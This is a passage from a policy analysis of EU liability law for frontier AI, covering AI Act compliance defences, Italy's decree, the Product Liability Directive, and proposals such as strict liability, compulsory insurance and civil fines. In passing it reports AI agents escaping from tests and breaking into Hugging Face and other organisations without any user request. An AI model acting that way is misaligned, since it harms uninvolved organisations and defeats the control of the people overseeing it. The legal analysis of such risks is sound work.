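A developer's best legal argument that compliance should shield it is that the AI Act is meant to create one set of rules for the whole EU. Under its first recital, member states may not restrict the development or sale of AI unless the Act allows it. If a German judge demanded more care than the Act does, the developer could call that a disguised national restriction. The claimants would reply that an award of damages does not stop anyone from selling a model, and that the Act expressly leaves rights to compensation unaffected. The claimants' reply looks stronger, but the CJEU has not ruled on the point.

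### The Italian clause

Under Italy's AI legislation, Decree 160/2026, conformity with the AI Act does not by itself exclude liability, even when it is certified, according to Mondaq and Studio Cataldi.

The clause may be narrower than it seems. In *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), the Italian government's June draft of the decree, it applies only to claims for damage resulting from a breach of the AI Act, so it would not cover claims against a developer that had complied with the Act. It would mainly help a claimant against a defendant that had breached one duty and cited its compliance with the others. The certificates it mentions are also for high-risk AI systems, and the Act provides none for general-purpose models.

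Full compliance is still not a defence in Italy. The government's *Relazione illustrativa atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), the explanatory report on the draft decree, presents the civil rules as a complement to existing liability regimes, so a victim of a fully compliant developer can still sue under the ordinary law of fault, but without the decree's presumption of causation.

### Defects that the law itself requires

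The new Product Liability Directive has a narrow compliance defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements, but merely meeting those requirements is not enough. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, which lawyers generally understood to cover only features that the law required.

Suppose the Commission used its powers under the AI Act to make a developer block all answers about a certain pesticide. If a poison control centre then got no answer from the model and a patient died, the developer could argue that the refusal was a defect the law had imposed.

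Most failures of frontier models would not fit the defence, because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but leaves the choice of method largely to them. If a developer chose a weak safeguard, the law did not require that choice. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so a developer would struggle to argue that anything in it is a legal requirement.

Under the directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements, but compliance creates no presumption that it is free of defects. Courts must consider safety requirements when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect, so compliance still helps the manufacturer.

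### Why compliance may protect a developer in practice

A judge who is free to require more care than the Act does must still decide how much more. In cases about cars or bridges, courts can draw on decades of accidents, earlier judgments and engineering textbooks, but in a case about a frontier model they would have little besides the Code, company documents and the opinions of a small number of specialists.

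In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its group's emissions, including those of its suppliers and customers, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. In November 2024 the court of appeal agreed that a company can owe more than climate legislation requires, but dismissed the claim, largely because it could not derive a percentage for one company from the scientific evidence. The environmental group Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court. The group had asked for an order rather than damages, but a judge deciding whether an AI developer accepted too much risk would have much the same difficulty setting a specific limit.

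The Code would be the obvious standard for judging a developer's care. It is detailed, about a thousand participants contributed to it, and in August 2025 the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that it was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Act's duties also overlap with what a negligence court considers. Teichmann argues that they broadly follow who controls a model and who can foresee its harms. A judge would probably hesitate to call a developer careless if it had followed the Code.

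Civil courts in Germany, France and Italy usually appoint their own experts on technical questions. Few people have tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, and many of them work for developers or for evaluators that developers pay. Government institutes and universities have some independent specialists whom courts could appoint, but an expert who has spent years testing models in the usual way is likely to consider that way reasonable.

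Compliance also deprives claimants of the presumption of causation where it depends on a breach of the AI Act, as it does under Italy's decree and would have done for high-risk systems under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In the earlier example of the patient who died after a cyberattack, disclosure and a presumption together gave the widow about a 39% chance of winning. If the developer had complied with the Act, she would lose the presumption, and her chance would fall to about 25%. If compliance also cut her chance of proving carelessness from 70% to 30%, her chance of winning would fall to about one in ten, below the one in eight she had before any reform.

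### One disaster and two possible judgments

Suppose a developer writes a safety framework based on the Code and decides that a catastrophe risk of up to 0.5% a year is acceptable. Its staff and outside evaluators estimate that a new model's risk is just below that limit. The developer sends its report to the AI Office, which raises no objection. It then releases the model without the €200m safeguard from the worked example, which would have cut the risk to 0.2%. The next year a criminal group uses the model to shut down power grids, people die, and the harm comes to €100bn.

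One judge might reason, as the German court did in the airbag case, that a company cannot define its own duty of care, and the developer chose the 0.5% limit itself. The developer also knew of a safeguard that cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average, so leaving it out would be careless under Learned Hand's formula. The AI Office's silence would not help the developer, since the Act does not require the Office to approve a release.

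Another judge might dismiss the claim, reasoning that the company had done everything the public authorities asked. It had set a limit, as the Code required, hired outside evaluators and reported honestly. No rule required the safeguard, the estimates of risk were rough guesses, and court-appointed experts testified that most competitors would have released the model too.

Which judgment is more likely depends on what the claimants attack. If they argue that 0.5% was too high, they have to persuade the court that another figure was right, which would be as hard for them as for the AI Office. If they can point to a precaution that a competitor already used, or that the developer's own testers recommended, the court can compare the developer's conduct with that. Compliance would therefore probably protect a developer better against claims that it accepted too much risk than against claims that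 it failed to fix a known weakness. This is a serious gap in liability, because whether to release a very capable model at all is a decision about how much risk to accept.

Claimants can also use the developer's framework against it. If the developer had released the model above its own limit, or had adjusted an estimate to stay below that limit, the claimants could quote the framework as proof of what the developer itself considered careful.

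Under the new Product Liability Directive, the developer's diligence would matter less. The bereaved families would have to show that the model was not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Few people know that a developer has set a limit of 0.5%, let alone agree with it. The developer could still point to its compliance with the Act and argue that no one could have discovered the defect.

### A floor or a ceiling

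Lawyers call a standard a floor if courts can demand more than it requires, and a ceiling if meeting it is enough to avoid liability. If the Code were a ceiling, a developer that complied with it would not have to fear damages, so liability would give it no reason to adopt a safeguard invented after the Code was written. The developer would also gain from keeping the Code weak, since the Code would determine both what the AI Office can demand and what victims can claim.

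But a ceiling also gives a developer a reason to reach it. The previous section's example split the safeguard into a part costing €120m a year, which the AI Act required, and an optional part costing €80m. Suppose the AI Office never enforces the Act, and a careless developer must pay for every accident up to the value of its assets. The table compares a complete defence for compliance with a rule under which a court has an even chance of requiring the whole safeguard.

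| Developer's assets | If compliance is a complete defence | If courts may demand more |
|---|---|---|
| Under €24bn | Buys nothing | Buys nothing |
| €24bn to €37bn | Buys the required part | Buys nothing |
| €37bn to €46bn | Buys the required part | Buys the required part |
| Over €46bn | Buys the required part | Buys the whole safeguard |

The complete defence makes developers in the second row more careful, because spending €120m protects them completely. It makes the richest developers less careful, including Anthropic and Alphabet, which are both in the last row. The figures are invented, but the pattern arises because richer companies have more to lose. If the AI Office enforced the Act properly, every developer would pay for what the Act requires anyway, and the defence would bring no benefit.

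Developers respond to what they expect courts to do, whatever the formal rule is. A developer with €50bn would stop paying for the part of the safeguard that goes beyond the AI Act once it thought there was more than a 54% chance that a court would accept compliance as enough. So even if European law formally treats compliance as only a minimum, developers could do no more than comply.

### The case for certainty

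The strongest argument for a ceiling is that judges assess a decision after they know how it turned out. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who decided beforehand, 24% thought it should. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference. A developer facing a court after thousands of deaths could reasonably fear that no amount of care would look like enough. If extra care would not protect it in court, liability gives it less reason to take that care.

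With a fixed standard, developers would also not have to meet 27 national versions of reasonable care, and insurers could check whether a developer met the standard before setting its premium.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they meet a stricter standard than the law now requires. Ball, an American policy researcher, thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, so he would have the government authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own approach to safety. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that it met a "heightened standard of care". In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort over its users' misuse of its models.

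The protection would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights laws. It also would not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because no user had asked them to. The checks would apply to the whole company, including models it used only internally, which the AI Act may not reach. Ball argues that rules based on individual models go out of date quickly. Competing private bodies could update their standards as safeguards improved, which would answer much of the objection that a ceiling holds safety standards to what rule-makers knew when they set them.

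Competition could also push standards down, because developers would prefer the body with the weakest requirements. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a lax body's authorisation. But private certification has failed in Europe before. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company that it paid. PIP deceived the inspectors, and a frontier developer could much more easily hide information about its models from a certifier.

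The trade would also appeal most to the developers that liability already deters best, because protection is worth most to those with a great deal to lose. A start-up with €1bn and a dangerous model would give up very little by staying out. If a criminal misused a protected developer's model, the victims would have to seek compensation from the criminal, who has usually vanished or has no money.

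A member state could copy only part of the plan, because the new Product Liability Directive forbids national law from limiting what a manufacturer owes for a defective product. In the cyberattack example, the patient's widow would keep her claim under the directive. But the hospital can sue only for fault, so it would have no claim against a certified developer for the €30m it spent rebuilding its systems.

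## Which changes to EU liability law would strengthen deterrence of catastrophes?

Ball would give developers more protection from lawsuits. In September 2026 four members of the European Parliament asked for the opposite, a new AI Liability Act. They were Axel Voss, Brando Benifei (an Italian Socialist who helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act), Michael McNamara (an Irish liberal) and Kim van Sparrentak (a Dutch Green).

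The act would let people and businesses claim compensation from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even for harm nobody foresaw, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, a Vietnamese news agency's report from Brussels. Supporters argue that current EU rules treat AI mainly as a product safety matter and do not fully cover compensation or models still in training and testing.

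### The debate in Parliament

In a written question to the Commission (E-10-2026-003743), lawmakers had also called for the withdrawn AI Liability Directive to be revived. Soares (2026) links to the question in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The subject came up again on 22 October, when Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg.

Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Virkkunen had gone further in Dublin a week earlier, repeatedly saying that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, Jahangir reports.

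The centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba calling the withdrawal "a big mistake". Van Sparrentak said that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and asked for an act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that the Greens and Socialists were living on another planet.

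Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, so the centre-right is also divided. He proposed an international inspection regime like the one for nuclear material, with compulsory testing before release, incident reports and liability.

Supporters of a new act have lost the recent votes. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee rejected the old proposal by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. On 3 December 2025 the legal affairs committee declined to challenge the proposal's withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* gives the date). Only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Parliament can formally request a proposal, as it did in 2020, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. A new act would also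 need the support of governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so its supporters would have to win over many governments that resisted the first one.

The debate also covers much besides catastrophes. In November Renew Europe, the liberal group in Parliament, held a seminar on chatbots that harm children, which it reported in *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026). Parents of an injured child are obvious claimants and easy to sympathise with, so a law addressing this kind of harm may win more votes than one addressing a disaster that has never happened. But a law designed around harm to children could leave frontier developers' incentives to prevent a catastrophe almost unchanged.

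### Strict liability for general-purpose models

The Future of Life Institute made the most far-reaching proposal. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) argued for strict liability for general-purpose AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. Fernandez wrote that victims cannot explain how such a system works and should not have to. Judges cannot say how much care is enough, she argued, because there are no agreed standards and even machine learning experts struggle to explain why a model produced a particular output. She also pointed out that developers impose risks on people who do not impose such risks on them. Some of that risk remains even when developers are careful, so only strict liability gives them a reason to do less of the dangerous activity.

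Her point about judges addresses the weakness of negligence described in the previous section. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide how much risk was acceptable, and following the Code of Practice would not be a defence.

The patient's widow in the cyberattack example would have to prove only that the model played a part in the attack. If she and every other claimant had a 70% chance of proving this, the €200m safeguard from the worked example would save €210m a year for a developer that could pay all damages in full, which is just enough for it to buy the safeguard. A developer with €50bn in assets would save only €105m a year, so it would not buy the safeguard.

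The law would also have to define what counts as playing a part. A criminal might use a model only to correct the spelling in a ransom note, and few people would want the developer to pay for the whole attack. Legislators could limit liability to cases where the model gave help that the criminal could not easily have found elsewhere. But then the widow would have to prove what the criminal could have done without the model, which would again lower her chance of winning.

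The 10^23 threshold is a hundred times lower than the AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk models, and the Commission has since adopted it as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Renting enough computing power to reach it probably costs around €100,000, so the rule would cover start-ups with almost no assets to lose. A threshold of 10^25 would concentrate the rule on companies that can pay large damages, though it would miss some capable models trained with less computing power.

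### Strict liability for high-risk systems

In a 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini instead recommends strict liability for the AI Act's high-risk systems. Victims would sue a single operator, the party that controls the system and profits from it, and that operator could then recover money from other companies in the supply chain. The regime would cover "physical or virtual harm", including damage to the AI system itself, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

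Bertolini thinks passing the old directive unchanged would have been even worse than withdrawing it, because it would have added complexity and made a better law harder to adopt later. He favours strict liability mainly because victims would get paid and companies could predict and insure their costs. He also expects companies to take more account of risk in advance, though he doubts whether product liability has made them safer.

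The proposal covers the wrong systems for deterring catastrophes. A general chat service would not count as high-risk, and neither would an unreleased coding agent that escapes from a test. If an electricity company used a frontier model to control its grid, the regime would apply, but the electricity company might be the operator that has to pay. It could recover the money from the developer only as far as their contract allowed. Developers' standard terms often limit their liability, which is one reason Fernandez wants developers to be strictly liable.

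Bertolini takes the idea of a single operator from the regulation that Parliament requested in 2020. That draft capped compensation for death or injury at €2m and would have reduced the awards to victims of the same incident if their total exceeded the cap. If the cap applied to a whole disaster, the €200m safeguard would save a strictly liable developer €6,000 a year.

### Extending the withdrawn directive

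A September 2024 study by the European Parliament's research service recommended widening the scope of the AI liability directive and adding strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. If the directive's evidence rules covered general-purpose AI, a claimant could see the developer's files about its chat service, and the court could presume fault if the developer refused to hand them over.

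Presumptions and disclosure together raised her chance of winning from one in eight to about 39% in the earlier example. A careless developer that expected to lose 39% of cases would save €196m a year by buying the safeguard, slightly less than it costs, so somewhat better evidence would change the decision. But the extension does nothing about a developer that meets the standard of care and still releases a dangerous model. It also adds little in Italy, which already has similar rules.

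### Liability for training and testing

Van Sparrentak's request addresses a gap that the July break-ins exposed. The new Product Liability Directive does not cover unreleased models, and the AI Act may not either. Uuk told Jahangir that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that could harm them.

The case for strict liability is unusually strong when an AI agent escapes during testing. The developer chooses the test, builds the environment it runs in and decides whether to switch off the safeguards. The organisations that the escaped agent breaks into play no part in the test and cannot prepare for it. German law already makes the owner of a pet dog pay for damage the dog does, without proof that the owner was careless, because the owner chose to keep an animal whose behaviour is unpredictable. An agent that escapes from a test onto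 the internet is similar enough that legislators could extend the principle to it.

Extending strict liability to internal testing could matter a good deal for catastrophes that start in the laboratory. Suppose half of the risk that the safeguard removes came from internal testing. If strict liability covered only released models, a developer with enough money to pay the damages would save €150m a year by adopting the safeguard, and it would refuse. Covering testing as well would double the saving to €300m.

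An EU liability act could normally apply to a test in California only if the damage occurred in Europe. Victims would also need someone to sue. The AI Act requires a developer to appoint a European representative before it sells a model in the EU, but a company that only trains and tests models has no such duty. The liability act could let victims sue in the country where the damage occurred, as they already can in Germany, but they would still have to enforce the judgment in America. Some victims, such as Hugging Face, will not sue regardless of the law.

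### Compulsory insurance with a public backstop

Insurers sell very little cover for AI catastrophes, so a law requiring developers to buy it would probably need the state to insure what private companies will not.

Suppose the strictly liable developer with €50bn had to insure the other €50bn of a €100bn disaster. The safeguard already saves the developer €150m a year in expected losses to its own assets. If private insurers covered €500m, roughly the most that Trout's industry contacts expected them to offer, and based their premium on the risk, the safeguard would save the developer another €1.5m a year. The state would insure the remaining €49.5bn. If the state charged the same fee with or without the safeguard, the total saving would be €151.5m, too little to justify the safeguard, and the developer would refuse it. If the fee matched the risk, the saving would be €300m, the full amount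 by which the safeguard reduces expected harm.

So the state's pricing matters far more than the private insurers'. Governments have found it difficult to set premiums according to risk. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank customers' savings, charged safe and reckless banks the same rate from the 1930s until 1993. Congress made it adjust premiums for risk after a wave of bank failures, but from 1996 most banks paid nothing for about a decade because the fund had reached the size the law required. Officials there also had enough bank failures to learn from, whereas a European insurer of AI catastrophes would have to rely on its own evaluations and the reports developers send to the AI Office.

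The yearly fee would also make managers notice a remote loss, but it would not make claims easier to win or expand the range of losses the law recognises. Insurers and the state would expect to pay only for successful claims, so if victims rarely won, even an accurately calculated premium would be too low to change the developer's decision.

### A public claimant for losses nobody owns

Wachter (2024) criticises the EU's liability rules for concentrating on material harm and ignoring immaterial, monetary and societal harm. A public claimant could recover some of these losses, as France allows for damage to nature. An AI Liability Act could let a national authority sue for the cost of an emergency response and for the part of the value of lost lives that relatives cannot claim.

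The second addition would change the worked example more, raising total damages for a disaster that kills 10,000 people from about €4.6bn under German awards to €80bn, the OECD's value for those lives. The safeguard would then save a strictly liable developer €240m a year instead of €14m, so the developer would buy it. But a developer with €50bn would save only €150m, so the reform works for large disasters only if the developer is very rich or has insurance.

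It could also leave bereaved families with less. If the developer had €50bn and owed €80bn in total, families owed €4.6bn would receive only about €2.9bn if all creditors were paid in proportion to their claims. The law should therefore rank the families' claims first. This would not weaken deterrence, because the developer would lose the same amount either way.

A government that supervises developers and then sues them might not be impartial. The CJEU considered a similar problem in 2012, after the Commission had fined Otis and other lift manufacturers for running a cartel and then sued them for overcharging for lifts in EU buildings. The court held that this did not violate the companies' right to a fair hearing, because an independent judge would decide whether the Commission had suffered any loss. A Brussels court later dismissed the claim because the Commission had not proved its loss,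 which suggests that public claimants do not win automatically.

### Civil fines in place of punitive damages

A civil fine paid to a public fund avoids the German objection that punitive damages enrich the victim. France caps such a fine at five times the company's gain, which is €1bn in the worked example. That is too small to deter anyone if a court imposes it only after a catastrophe.

The fine could be enough if courts also imposed it after near misses. Suppose a developer without the safeguard has a near miss once every four years and pays the maximum each time. Its fines would average €250m a year, more than the safeguard costs. To set the fine, a court needs to know only what the company saved by omitting the safeguard, which its accounts should show. Weil's punitive damages, by contrast, require an estimate of the probability of human extinction.

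The French text would need two changes. It would have to cover gross negligence as well as deliberate fault, because a developer that thought its test environment was secure has probably not committed a deliberate fault. It would also have to cover harm to a single victim, because it now requires harm to several people or organisations. The three organisations that Anthropic's models entered might meet that condition, but Hugging Face alone would not.

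A civil fine would overlap with the AI Act's administrative fines. Its main advantage would be that a national prosecutor could seek one even if the Commission did not want to upset the US government. Like Weil's proposal, it would do little about a danger that gives no warning, and it could lead developers to hide near misses.

### The case against new rules

The AI Act applies before anyone is hurt, but it may not be enough to deter catastrophes, because its fines are small compared with the harm and the AI Office may not notice a missing safeguard. In an interview that Soares describes, Benifei gives a different reason for not relying on the Act alone, which is that fines punish a company without compensating anyone. That is a good argument for helping victims, but it does not show that liability would make developers more careful.

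Parliament's internal market committee objected that the Commission had justified the AI Liability Directive with hypothetical scenarios, and said the EU should first see how the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive work, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. Waiting makes sense for ordinary accidents, which will soon produce court cases to learn from, but less so for catastrophes, because the most informative evidence would come from a disaster.

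Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that the possibility of lawsuits already gives laboratories a reason to test their models (reported in Méchin, 2026, *IA : face aux dangers, la justice se prépare à répondre*). That incentive exists, but in the earlier example a victim relying on ordinary fault-based liability won only one case in eight.

Others would leave the matter to national law. Italy has shown that a member state can act alone, and its courts will test the new rules before the rest of the EU has to decide. Voss answered in 2025 that 27 different liability laws already exist and that combining them would not burden companies (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). Bertolini expects the differences between national laws to grow.

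National liability rules deter less than EU-wide ones because each country's rules usually cover only damage within its borders. Italian law, for example, normally applies only to damage in Italy, which has about 13% of the EU's population. Suppose the €100bn of harm fell evenly across the EU's population and better rules on evidence raised victims' chance of winning from 12.5% to 39%. A careless developer's expected liability would rise by about €17m a year if only Italy had those rules, and by about €130m a year if every member state had them.

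Andreas Schwab, a German conservative, and Kokalari have questioned the Commission about the effect on small companies and start-ups, according to Vixio's *MEPs Challenge Commission On AI Overregulation*. Lawsuits and insurance cost small companies more in proportion to their revenue. At the prices Trout's contacts expected, €100m of catastrophe cover would cost €6m to €10m a year, which many start-ups could not afford.

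Zenner, who runs Voss's parliamentary office, argues in *Europe struggles to address AI liability* that clear rules would benefit small companies by replacing uncertain liability with a risk that insurers can price. He also argues that developers are usually best placed to manage that risk. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, adds that fragmented rules favour big technology firms, which have the lawyers to deal with them. Zenner's and CEPS's arguments are convincing for a small business that builds its product on someone else's model. They do not apply to a start-up that trains a dangerous model itself, and exempting such a start-up would remove liability from a company that already has too little to lose.

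### Does liability slow innovation?

The best evidence comes from medical devices. In the 1980s Vitek, a small American company, sold jaw implants coated with Teflon, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them, and stopped supplying materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers withdrew too.

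*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, while patenting of new polymers by suppliers such as DuPont did not change significantly. Liability had hurt the companies that depended on these suppliers more than the suppliers themselves.

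Like DuPont, frontier developers supply a general-purpose component to thousands of other companies, so DuPont's withdrawal from implants is a serious warning. Under strict liability, a developer might refuse to serve hospitals or power companies because the revenue was not worth the risk. Some refusals would prevent accidents, and others would deprive patients of useful tools. However, DuPont could give up implants easily because they brought in little money, whereas a frontier developer could not give up most of its customers.

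In contrast, Galasso and Luo's earlier study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found that patents for medical devices fell by about 14% when American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice. A likely reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less use for devices that make treatment safer. Similarly, liability could increase demand for tools that monitor AI agents or detect attacks. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, and with less only when they were very high.

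Supporters of common EU rules can also cite a 2020 estimate by Parliament's research service. It found that the rules could add €54.8bn to the EU economy by 2030 through more research and development, or €498.3bn including benefits such as fewer accidents. These figures predate ChatGPT and depend on many assumptions, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

None of these studies concerns a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A 36% fall in new implants is a loss to patients, with little gain to anyone else. If liability delayed a frontier model by a few months, society would lose some benefits but gain time to find the model's dangers. In the earlier example, where a model's safety costs and expected harm together exceeded its revenue, not releasing the model was the better outcome.

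The table compares the proposals with the five conditions for full deterrence.

| Proposal | Damages equal the harm | Someone sues | The claimant can prove the case | The developer can pay | Managers take remote losses seriously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for general-purpose models | No change | Slightly more likely | No need to prove fault, but causation remains | No change | No change |
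| Strict liability for high-risk systems | Adds some virtual harm | Easier, with one defendant | Easier, but rarely against a frontier developer | No change | No change |
| Withdrawn directive extended to general-purpose AI | No change | Slightly more likely | Easier, but fault remains | No change | No change |
| Liability for training and testing | Adds harm from unreleased models | More victims have a claim | Much easier if liability is strict | No change | No change |
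| Compulsory insurance with a public backstop | No change | No change | No change | Yes, up to the insured amount | Yes, through the yearly premium |
| Public claimant | Adds public costs and more of the value of lives | Yes, for those losses | No change | Harder, because claims are larger | No change |
| Civil fines, including for near misses | Partly makes up for unpaid harm | A prosecutor can act | A serious fault still needs proof | Usually, because fines are smaller | More likely, because near misses are more frequent |
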